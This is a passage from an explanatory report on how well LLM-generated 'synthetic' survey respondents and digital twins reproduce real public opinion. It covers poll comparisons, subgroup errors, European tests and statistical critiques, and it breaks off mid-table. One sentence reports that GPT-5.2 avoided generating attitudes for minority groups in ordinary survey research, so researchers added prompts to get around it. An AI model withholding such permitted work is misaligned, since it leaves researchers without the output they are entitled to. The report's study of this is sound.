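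None of these reports gives the number of Pacific Islanders who took part, but it must have been small. They make up between 0.2% and 0.5% of Americans, depending on whether the count includes people of mixed ancestry, so a representative sample of 1,500 would contain between three and eight. If Pacific Islanders as a whole split evenly on a yes-or-no question, five of them chosen at random would give a result at least 30 points from the true share three times out of eight. Even a model that predicted the true share exactly would therefore often appear as inaccurate as GPT-4o-mini did.

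The 30-point figure is too unreliable to use as the model's error for small groups. The 8-point average is much more reliable because it comes from larger groups, so chance accounts for much less of it.

According to Verasight's June 2026 report, the first test was off by roughly 15 points on average for both Hispanic and Black respondents. That is hard to reconcile with the original report, which gives an error of 4 points for Hispanic disapproval of Trump.

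### GPT-5 and GPT-5.2

In a September 2025 report, Morris and colleagues tested whether a newer model and richer personas would help. They had GPT-5 reason step by step and added each person's 2024 voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. This version came within 1 point of the human result on which party people would vote for in the 2026 congressional elections, but it was the least accurate of the four versions on Trump approval and missed by 11.3 points on immigration. A different version did best on each of the three questions, so a user who checked only one question could not have chosen well for the others.

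*LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior* (Morris and Leff, 2025) found larger errors on questions about brands and products. Verasight then invited pollsters and market researchers to submit their own questions. It asked 2,000 adults these questions in December 2025 and had GPT-5.2 answer them as personas of the same people. The model tended to avoid generating attitudes for minority groups, so the researchers had to add instructions to get around this.

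Across 52 single-answer questions, Morris and Leff found that the model's average error was 14.5 percentage points per answer option. The average was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The model did best on questions where party decides the answer, missing by 2.5 points on restrictions on Black Lives Matter protests and by 3.8 on interest in visiting an imaginary "Trump Land" theme park. It did worst on personal experience and everyday judgments, such as whether the respondent had received inadequate medical care (30 points). The researchers excluded questions that allowed several answers from the average because the model did so badly on them. On one of these questions, 40% of people chose an option that the model never chose.

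Morris and Leff focus on results for the whole sample, but Verasight's online tables for *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* give human and synthetic answers by group. The table below compares people in the lowest and highest income bands on three of the questions, combining the answers that count as a yes.

| Answer | Humans under $50,000 | Humans over $150,000 | Gap | Synthetic under $50,000 | Synthetic over $150,000 | Gap |
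|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A degree is extremely or somewhat important in the job market | 59% | 76% | +17 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Health care was always or usually easy to get | 73% | 84% | +11 | 0% | 96% | +96 |
| Unplugs from all devices at least a few times a week | 49% | 42% | −7 | 3% | 39% | +36 |

When asked about the value of a degree, all the synthetic respondents answered "somewhat important", whatever their age, income, sex, education, party or race. On health care, the model turned a modest difference between poor and rich into a gap of 96 points. On unplugging, it gave the richer group a large lead that the human answers don't show. About 1,000 people answered each question, so the human gaps of 7 and 11 points may be partly due to chance, but the 96-point gap is too large for that.

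In these three questions, the same model, using the same prompt in the same survey, both erased and exaggerated group differences. Three questions are too few to show which kind of error is most common.

When Morris and Leff plotted the model's shares against the human ones, the slope was 0.82 instead of 1. They took this as a sign that the model falls back on more even distributions when it is uncertain. But a model that puts everyone on one option can also produce a slope below 1 if it sometimes picks the wrong option. Suppose 80% of people choose a certain answer on each of ten questions. If the model assigns that answer to everyone on seven questions and to no one on the other three, its average share is 70%, which looks more moderate than the human 80%. Verasight's tables contain all-or-nothing answers like these.

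### Simulated voters built from census records

Verasight's fourth political test was an attempt to give the method its best chance. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, built a system called THESEUS, which works in these steps:

1. It draws 1,000 adult citizens from anonymous census records, with their real age, sex, race, education, income and location.
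2. Census records contain no political opinions. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews therefore fill in a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of the person's own finances and a source of news.
3. GPT-5.4 reads each profile and gives a probability for every answer to 16 questions. A profile might be 65% likely to approve of Trump, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely not to know.
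4. The researchers weight the results to match the population, as they would for a poll.

These are not digital twins in the usual sense, because no simulated voter corresponds to a real person whose political views anyone recorded.

The average topline error was 6.6 points. THESEUS missed by only 1.8 points on the congressional vote and 2.1 on Trump approval, about as close as a second real poll of 1,000 people would come. That is impressive, although these are the two questions where the public least needs another estimate. The error was 11.0 points on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, and 12.8 on how much people had heard about the January 2026 American strike in Venezuela.

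Unlike the model in the first test, GPT-5.4 produced undecided respondents, but its prompt stated that 18% to 35% of people say "don't know" on obscure policy questions and 2% to 5% on familiar ones. The better match on this point is therefore weak evidence of what the model would have predicted without those figures.

Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 barely changed the topline error, which fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as Hou and Wang's formula predicts. Step-by-step reasoning about each profile helped more, cutting the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Giving the model the latest news made most answers worse, because it applied the national mood to every individual.

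Errors were higher for subgroups than for the topline, mostly in the high single digits for race and age and between 7.6 and 9.6 points for education. Errors by party were surprisingly high, at 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Small samples can't be the reason, since these are among the largest groups in any American poll. THESEUS's estimates for both parties were too close to an even split, understating how far Democrats lean left and Republicans lean right.

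Morris and colleagues find it paradoxical that the model did not do the same to Black voters, young people or college graduates, who also lean heavily to one side. The design of THESEUS offers a likely explanation. Race, age and education are real data from the census record. Party, ideology and past vote are predictions, each made by a separate statistical model from demographics and location. If a group of people with identical demographics is half Democrats who voted for Kamala Harris and half Republicans who voted for Trump, a system that draws party and vote separately will make half of its Democrats Trump voters. A language model is right to place such a mixed profile near the center.

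The researchers looked for errors in this step only by checking the national totals for each trait. Drawing each trait separately would get those totals right but lose the connection between traits. They also estimate that the step accounts for 3.6 of the 6.6 points, leaving about 3.0 for the language model. But the 3.6 is the error in the traits that the system filled in, and an error in one quantity can't be subtracted from an error in another. The compression between parties may therefore come mostly from the simulated people rather than GPT-5.4. Running the test with real respondents' party, ideology and vote in the profiles would settle the matter.

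### The 2026 Senate elections

An election is a stricter test than a poll because the result does not yet exist when the model makes its prediction. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, researchers forecast 14 competitive races and froze their forecasts five weeks before election day. They drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million population cells adjusted to the 2024 election result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated how each persona would vote.

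| | Synthetic forecast | Polling averages, same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

These errors are measured on the margin between the two parties. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is about 4.2 points in each candidate's share of the two-party vote, so the figures are roughly twice as large as they would be on the scale of the earlier tests.

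Squared errors can be split into a part that is common to all the races and a part that varies between them. Without their average Republican lean, the synthetic forecasts would have had a typical error of about 6.0 points and the polls one of about 5.2. Most of the polls' advantage therefore came from a smaller national lean, and the model ranked the states nearly as well as the polls did.

Fourteen races influenced by the same national mood are a small sample, so one extra correct winner is not meaningful evidence. Still, the polls did better on both error measures, even though the model had an advantage because its personas already incorporated the 2024 result.

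Verasight also compared each group of synthetic voters with the same group in the CNN Voter Poll. The divides between groups were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but they were too small. The largest errors were for young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 was also less accurate for such independents in the first silicon sample. The personas for all three groups contain little political history for a model to use.

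### Republicans, Black adults and party stereotypes

The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that runs its own survey panel, published a large study in September 2026. Pew has less to gain from the failure of synthetic samples than Verasight does, though it is not neutral either. In the study, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) used digital twins and concluded that they estimate public opinion poorly. Errors were especially large for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith and colleagues also report that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

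Models also had trouble with Republicans in a test that didn't use Pew's method. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, one of the largest American political surveys, with 17,673 respondents. The paper is an unfinished draft. Its abstract counts 18 models, but its table of errors by party lists 31, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. All 31 had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. The median error for Republicans ranged from 19.0 points for GPT-5 mini to 33.8 for the worst model. The section on causes covers why models misjudge such a large and widely discussed group.

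Accurate overall estimates did not guarantee accurate estimates for each party. Gemini 3 Flash had one of the lowest overall errors, with a median of 6.7 points over the 30 issues, but its median error was 20.0 points for Democrats and 33.3 for Republicans. Most of the error must have cancelled out when the parties were combined.

According to the draft, accuracy "deteriorates substantially for less common groups", such as Black Republicans. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model but the only one with a detailed breakdown, are less clear-cut than this claim.

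| Group | People | Average error (points) | Issues with the right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| White independents | 3,803 | 16.5 | 67% |
| Black independents | 514 | 18.9 | 83% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

Party matters far more than rarity to the average error. The error for Black Republicans is slightly smaller than for white Republicans, who are 34 times as numerous in the survey. Among Democrats and independents, the rarer group has the larger error, by 2 to 4 points. Errors are 6 to 13 points larger for Republicans than for Democrats.

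The results in the last column support the draft's claim better. The model correctly identified the majority view among Black Republicans on only 15 of the 30 issues, no better than chance. More evenly divided opinion in this group may partly explain this, since it makes the majority easier to get wrong, but an average error of 27 points would be enough to produce the same result. A client could not have relied on the model to learn what Black Republicans think, and would have been about as badly misled about the size of support among white Republicans.

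Shor and colleagues trace the errors to the models relying heavily on party stereotypes. They placed real and synthetic respondents on a single left-to-right scale based on all 30 answers. Of the 27 models in this comparison, 26 overstated the distance between the parties, and 22 more than doubled it.

The order of the facts in the persona also affected the results. The researchers shuffled the facts 100 times for 200 respondents with GPT-3.5 Turbo, without changing the wording. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life had the widest range, from 21% to 41%. The standard deviation across the shuffles was between 1 and 4 points for every issue, so the order usually matters much less than the party does.

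Verasight's simulated voters understated the differences between the parties, while Shor and colleagues' models exaggerated them. Differences in method could explain this. Shor and colleagues used each real person's stated party and had the model pick a single answer, which can make a divided group look unanimous. THESEUS asked for probabilities, which avoids that problem, but then attached party labels that may not have fitted the rest of the profile. A finding that language models exaggerate or flatten partisanship may therefore reflect the procedure as much as the model.

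Results vary with the topic and the model as well as the procedure. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering subjects from crime and health to technology. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Two models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. On some questions about access to services, the models erased group differences, the opposite of what GPT-5.2 did with income and health care in Verasight's survey.

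Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Overall, Ratto would have estimated particular groups' answers more accurately by assigning the survey's average answer to every group than by using the models. *Population Fidelity* found similar results with data from five countries. Because the direction of the error changes with the topic and the model, a researcher can't correct the answers by enlarging or reducing all the group differences by a fixed amount.

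## Digital twins of 2,000 Americans

A typical persona prompt contains about ten facts, while a digital twin uses hundreds of a person's answers or a long interview. If models are inaccurate for some groups mainly because they have too little information about the members, twins should be more accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin "by design a lossy representation", so the useful test is how much the extra information improves accuracy.

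### From 500 answers to a twin

The largest public dataset for this purpose comes from Columbia University. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed Americans from Prolific, an online panel, in four rounds in early 2025. The 2,509 people who completed the first round matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity, and 2,058 of them finished all four rounds. They spent 2.4 hours on average and earned $37.

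Of the 500 questions, 14 covered demographics, including party, ideology, income and religion. Another 279 came from personality tests, 85 from tests of reasoning and knowledge, and 34 from measures of economic preferences, such as patience and appetite for risk. The remaining 88 either repeated classic experiments on human judgment or asked whether people would buy 40 products at given prices.

To build a twin, the researchers write out one person's questions and answers as plain text, put the text in a prompt, and ask a language model to answer a new question as that person. Every twin uses the same model. For their first test, they left the last 88 questions out of the prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini answer them. The participants answered those questions twice, at least two weeks apart, which showed how consistent each person's answers were.

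The score for each answer depends on its distance from the real one:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%, and people answering the same questions again averaged 81.7%. Random answers scored 59.2%, because an answer that is slightly off still gets most of the credit.

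On some questions, the twins' overall responses were far from those of the people surveyed. When Toubia and colleagues asked about taking a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to protect against a flu with a 10% risk, about 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of twins. About 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of twins opposed them.

### Nineteen new studies

A model's training data may include accounts of classic experiments, so for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same panel back for 19 new studies, some with entirely new material. They preregistered the studies, publishing their plans and main measures in advance. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people took part, and GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, acting as each participant's digital twin. The 164 outcomes ranged from willingness to share a news article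 to views on hiring algorithms.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding 486 answers to the 14 demographic ones raised accuracy by 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance. The correlation improved more clearly. (It is above zero even for a model that knows nothing about the person, because participants saw different versions of some questions.)

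Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, missing each by 1 point. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which still misses each by 1 point but puts the two people in the right order. On the actual question, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic personas to 0.555 with full twins, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The full twins' prompts included the person's answers to anxiety and depression tests, which probably explains why the correlation rose so much on this question.

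The twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. The squared error of a random sample's average is 1/n in the same units, so a miss of that size corresponds to interviewing about eight people. (The researchers round this to ten.)

The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's answers, but none solved the problem. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. A summary one-tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well.

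### What a correlation of 0.20 means

The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other can explain. A correlation of 0.20 therefore explains 4% of the variation. The typical error of such a prediction is √(1 − 0.04), or about 0.98, times the error of guessing the average for everyone, a reduction of about 2%.

A correlation of 0.20 is also a weak guide to who will score higher. If the answers follow normal distributions, the chance that the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order is

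½ + arcsin(0.20)/π = 56%

A coin toss would be right half the time. This small advantage could still help a company choose whom to contact from a list of a million customers, but the company would learn little about any one of them.

Much of the remaining variation may be unpredictable from this kind of data. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on other participants' real answers to each new question. Even with 650 people's answers and the full 500-question profiles, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which need no human answers to the new question, matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of one trained on about 75.

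### The five distortions

*Insufficient individuation* means twins stay too close to the model's default answer. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.175 from the answer of a model given no personal data and by 0.252 from the real person's answer.

*Stereotyping* means relying too heavily on demographics. The full twins' answers differed from those of the demographic personas by only 0.132. In a study of fees and surcharges, liberals favored regulation more than conservatives did, but the twins' answers overstated liberals' support.

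These distances overstate both problems somewhat. People's answers contain chance variation that no method can predict, so even an excellent forecast will often be closer to another forecast than to the person's answer. Good forecasts should also vary less than the answers they predict. The narrow spread still matters when twins replace a survey sample, because it hides unusual views.

*Representation bias* means that accuracy differs between groups. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The researchers found this by training XGBoost to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics, then varying one trait at a time.

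*Ideological biases* shift answers in a consistent direction. Compared with their human counterparts, the twins trusted other people more, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They also gave ideas lower creativity ratings when told a human had produced them.

*Hyper-rationality* means that the twins' answers show too much knowledge and too few human mistakes. Their answers about marketplace fees, for example, were much more accurate than people's. In another study, people tended to stay in a green energy plan if it was the default, but the twins didn't. For organ donation, however, the twins showed a strong default effect and the human participants showed none. The twins were probably reproducing the result of a famous paper on organ donation defaults.

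### Twins built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported much more encouraging results in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views. It used a script that sociologists had written for another project and added follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then took personality tests, played economic games and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. GPT-4o predicted each person's answers from the full transcript of their interview.

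The twins' answers matched the real person's on 68.9% of the General Social Survey questions, while people repeated their own answers 81.3% of the time when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the paper's best-known result, a normalized accuracy of 85%. Twins given only demographic information reached 71%.

The division is reasonable because a twin should not be penalized when people contradict themselves, but it allows normalized accuracy to exceed 100%. Suppose someone answers yes with a probability of 80% each time. Two of that person's answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a twin that always answers yes will match the person 80% of the time and have a normalized accuracy of 118% (80/68).

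In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, after removing 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. Giving everyone the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, so zero is not a realistic starting point either. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by retest accuracy | Progress from most common answer to retest |
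|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin, demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin, interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A normalized accuracy of 87% thus corresponds to about half the possible improvement over a method that uses no personal information. This is still a large gain, and almost none of it came from demographics.

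Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, and another holds shares in it. They collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Accuracy by education, income and ideology

In the 2024 version, interviews reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups from 12.4 to 7.9 points, and the gap between racial groups from 3.3 to 2.1. The gap between men and women was already small and barely changed. The 2026 revision also reports how much people's own consistency differs between groups. The figures below are gaps in percentage points between the best- and worst-scoring groups.

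| Groups compared | Twins, demographics only | Twins, interview | Twins, interview and survey | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Political views | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Religious attendance | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Giving the twins more information reduced the gaps in accuracy by education, income and political views, but not the gap by religious attendance. When the twins had both the interview and survey answers, the remaining gaps were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people repeated their own answers. The twins were least accurate for people who hadn't finished high school and those with household incomes under $10,000, who also changed their own answers most. Only 2.3% of the sample, about 24 people, hadn't finished high school, so the estimate for that group is imprecise.

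The Columbia study compared groups on raw accuracy, so some of the higher accuracy for educated and richer people may come from their more stable answers rather than from the model representing their views better.

The Columbia twins predicted moderates relatively well, but the interview twins predicted them relatively badly. Different scoring may explain this. Columbia's measure gives partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers near the middle of the scale will never be far from a moderate. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the General Social Survey.

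All these gaps concern how well twins match individuals, not how accurate a poll of twins would be for each group. Using interviews and survey answers together cut the average error in the mean answer from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations for the whole sample. Pew's twins still produced large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

Twins can also show false differences between groups. Park and colleagues ran five experiments and checked whether the effects differed by ideology, party, gender, race, age or education, making 30 comparisons. The human data showed two differences, about as many as chance would produce. Twins built from both interviews and survey answers showed 12, 11 of them absent from the human data. The human sample may have been too small to detect some real differences, but a researcher relying on the twins would have had little reason to trust those 11.

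### Why the two studies can both be right

An accuracy of 85% is compatible with a correlation of 0.20, since the Columbia panel alone produced similar figures. Its twins reached 88% of people's retest accuracy in the first test and a correlation of 0.20 in the 19 new studies. Random answers would have reached 72% on the accuracy measure.

The correlations in the two papers also measure different things. Both compare people's answers with their twins', but Park and colleagues calculate the correlation across several questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculate it across people for each question. If nearly everyone rates honesty highly and tax increases poorly, a twin that gives each item its average rating will have a high correlation across questions with almost any individual, but its answers won't distinguish one individual from another. Claude Opus 5.5's correlation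 across the economic games was higher with demographics alone (0.56) than with the interview (0.48).

Differences in measurement can't fully explain the gap, because the interviews raised exact-match accuracy by 9 points over demographics alone, while Columbia's 500 answers added almost nothing on its own measure. The most likely reason is that the interviews were more closely related to the questions being predicted. An interview about someone's life, work and political views reveals a lot about how they would answer the General Social Survey, while a personality test reveals much less about whether they would value a digital certificate for a luxury product.

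The survey-based twins provide some support for this explanation. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins from questionnaire answers but removed every question in the same category as the one they wanted to predict. These twins reached a normalized accuracy of 76%, compared with 85% for the interview twins. In 2026, the researchers removed only the question itself, and the survey twins scored about the same as the interview twins, at 69.3% and 69.4%. The model and the number of people also changed between the tests, so the different results can't be attributed to the removed questions alone.

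Claude Opus 5.5 may also be better at using personal information than the models in the Columbia study. Running it on Columbia's public data would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

Even perfect twins would give imprecise results for small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have only about 21 members in a panel of 2,058, so its results would have a sampling margin of error of about 21 percentage points on an evenly split question. Reducing that margin would require recruiting and questioning more members of the group, an expense that synthetic samples are meant to avoid.

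## Tests in Europe and other regions

Most of the tests so far involved Americans, who are heavily represented in the English text that language models learn from. But the best evidence that models can describe groups well comes from a European test that gave the models the national result as a starting point.

### Predicting how a group differs from its country

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on an easier task than producing a silicon sample. Each prompt contained a survey question, the national result and a description of a group in that country, and the model estimated the group's result. For example, if 40% of a country's adults trust their parliament, the model had to judge how much higher or lower the share is among people with university degrees.

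The test used 400 randomly chosen pairs of group and question from recent European opinion surveys. The Claude models' average error, measured as total variation distance, was just over 6 points. On *SimBench*, which used different questions and did not give models the national result, the best model's error for groups was 18.3 points.

A low error can simply mean that most groups resemble the whole country. Imam therefore also measured *direction agreement*, which only considers answers on which a group clearly differs from its country. If p is the group's published share for an answer, p₀ is the national share and n is the number of people surveyed in the group, the difference counts when

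|p − p₀| > 1.96 × √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Direction agreement is the percentage of these differences for which the model's prediction falls on the same side of p₀ as the group's actual share. With a national share p₀ of 40% and 400 people in the group, a difference counts only if the group's share is at least 4.8 points from 40%. If the group's share is 47%, any prediction above 40% is correct, whether 41% or 70%.

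There were 382 differences of this size, and a few are probably still due to chance. The Claude models got the direction right for 79.3% to 82.9% of them, depending on the model and whether the prompt included worked examples. The table shows the results for prompts with examples.

| Method | Direction right | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imam's fine-tuned model | 84.3% | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.9% | 6.2 |
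| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.9% | 6.1 |
| Statistical baseline | 76.8% | 6.8 |

The scoring somewhat favors the Claude models. They answered in whole percentages and predicted exactly the national figure for 14% to 20% of the shares. Imam counted each of these as half right, the score expected from random guessing. Counting them as wrong would lower the Claude models' scores to roughly 70% to 76%. When the models predicted a difference, they got its direction right 87% to 88% of the time.

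The statistical baseline predicts a group's answers without a language model. For each group in each country, it takes the group's usual difference from the national result on earlier questions with the same answer options and adds it to the new national result. If young Italians have typically chosen "strongly agree" 3 points less often than Italians as a whole, the baseline subtracts 3 points from the national figure for "strongly agree" whenever those options appear. It uses no information about a question's topic beyond what the answer options reveal, but still gets the direction of the difference right about three times out of four.

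Reading the question therefore seems to have added only 3 to 8 percentage points. The 95% interval for the fine-tuned model's lead over the baseline is 2.8 to 12.4 points, so the Claude models' smaller lead could be partly chance.

### A model trained on published group results

Imam fine-tuned an open-weight language model with a few tens of billions of parameters on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 European countries, covering over 10,000 questions. The model learns only how a group's result differs from the reference figure in the prompt, and returns that figure unchanged if it has no adjustment to make. It performed as well as the Claude models on the 400 pairs, and it runs on a single graphics card.

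The model predicts well mostly on the families of surveys in its training data. Imam tested it on four other sources: a social attitudes survey, a study of attitudes to migration, a transit operator's passenger survey and a set of travel surveys. On all four, giving every group the national figure was more accurate than using the model. In the migration study, the model missed by 5.1 points and the national figure by 4.2. On the travel surveys, the model got the direction right only 56% of the time. The Claude models were also more accurate than this model on questions whose wording was not in its training data, missing by 3.3 and 3.7 points compared with 4.7.

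Imam proposes a rule for when to ignore the model. Half of a survey's questions are used to determine when the model's adjustments help, and the rule uses the national figure when they don't. In a test with an earlier version of the model, the rule rejected 98% of the adjustments for the transit survey. Setting up such a rule requires some group results from the survey's human respondents.

### How much the national figure helps

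All the newest opinion surveys in Imam's collection together contain 183,544 pairs of group and question. Across these pairs, the national figure was off by 7.2 points on average and the fine-tuned model by 6.5. Although the model predicted the direction correctly five times out of six, its average error was only about a tenth smaller than that of the national figure.

One reason is that the groups are broad. People in each group share one or two traits (age, sex, education or region), and most groups do not differ much from their country as a whole. Another reason is sampling error. With 250 people in a group and four equally popular answers, even a perfect prediction would miss the published result by about 4.4 points, so part of the remaining error is probably noise that no method could remove.

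*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* reports that, in American results, adding the survey's overall result to the prompt as a starting figure raised the worth of Claude Fable 5.2's estimates from 27 interviews per group to 163.

In Imam's example, a simulation of a planned metro closure, the fine-tuned model predicted without a reference figure that 45% of affected riders would change their behavior. When given a standard transport estimate of 9.3% as a reference, it predicted 11.8%. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody knows which figure is most accurate, but the result without a reference is not encouraging because the model barely responded to the length of the delay.

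Imam founded the company that sells a simulation platform based on the fine-tuned model. Other researchers can't reproduce the model's results exactly, because Imam has not released it or named the surveys used to train it. These concerns apply less to the figures for Claude, since Imam had no commercial reason to overstate a rival's accuracy and anyone with similar survey data can repeat the test. However, some of the published results may have been in the Claude models' training data.

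### Country names and personal details

A researcher without a national result has to rely on the persona. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used the European Social Survey to test which parts of a persona matter. Wang took 685 people from each of 30 countries and described each person with up to 20 facts, including age, education, income, political leaning and region. Two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), answered 42 questions as each person.

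For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the 30 simulated country averages and the real ones. The table gives the median correlation across questions for Qwen, the better of the two models.

| Information used | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Sex, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Sex, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |
| Average of neighboring countries, no language model | 0.55 |

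Nearly all the accuracy came from the country's name. Adding income, education and work lowered the correlation, as did adding political views. Wang concludes that the model applies a general assumption about each country and does not adjust it for personal details.

Another of Wang's experiments complicates this conclusion. When the personas included the wrong country, the answers matched people's real countries less well than when no country was given, so the model was clearly using the name. But the answers matched the named country hardly any better than the real one. If the name had overridden everything else, they should have matched it much more closely. Other details in the profiles probably still indicated the real country and shifted the answers toward it.

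Within each country, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the real people. The median correlation was at most 0.03 for either model, compared with 0.21 for a simple regression on five demographic traits. The personas included such traits, so the prompts contained useful information that the models' answers did not reflect. When Wang reran the same prompts, 95% of the variation within countries proved to be random. A researcher could not have used these answers to compare young and old Italians, or rich and poor ones.

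The prompts caused part of the failure. Most questions came with only a range of numbers, such as 1 to 5, and no explanation of which end meant agreement, while human respondents saw labeled answers. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, most severely on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where the correlation was −0.82. Labeling the ends of the scale largely fixed the backwards rankings in a test on 22 questions. It also raised the correlation within countries from 0.01 to 0.08, which is still low.

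The simulated countries were also too alike. With all 20 facts in the prompt, their averages varied only 28% as much as the real ones. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found a similar pull towards the middle of a map that groups countries by their values. Models that answered as a "typical person" landed among Europe's Catholic countries. Naming another country moved the answers only part of the way towards that country's real position.

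The average of neighboring countries estimated the level of each country's answers with an average error of 6% of the scale, compared with 18% for Qwen. Larger models probably do better than Wang's two. In a similar comparison on seven survey programs, in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, another population's real answer to the same question was worth about 10 respondents. That was more than any of the five small open-weight models but less than Claude Fable 5.2, which was worth 23.

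Personal details also affect the answers of newer models much more. In the test by Suchecki and Florès, which used the same European survey, simulated answers matched individuals better than in Wang's. However, the comparison pools people from 28 countries, so differences between countries contribute to the match. The personas also included each person's values, such as how much they care about tradition or security. Unlike Wang's models, these exaggerated the effect of personal traits. Differences between personas produced variation equal to 62% of the total human variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini, while the same traits accounted for only 19% among the real people.

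The newer models relied especially heavily on values, and on whichever fact in the persona was closest in meaning to the question. They would tend to give a traditional answer for someone described as attached to tradition, even though many such people answer otherwise. Wang's finding that details barely matter is therefore best read as a result about small models and plain demographic profiles. With richer profiles and stronger models, the greater risk is that the model exaggerates differences between kinds of people.

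### The age gap in loneliness

*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) tested a difference between groups that many people would guess wrongly. In the 2022 EU Loneliness Survey, adults under 35 were lonelier on average than those aged 65 or older in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Respondents reported how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated. Each answer scored 1 to 3 points, for a total of 3 to 9.

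The researchers compared two ways of using a model. In one, the model answered the three questions as a person from a given age group and country, 50 times for each of three prompt wordings. In the other, it estimated how the whole group's total scores were distributed. The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's, so a negative number means the younger group is lonelier.

| | France | Italy | Poland | Sweden |
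|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | −1.00 | −0.89 | −1.10 | −1.30 |
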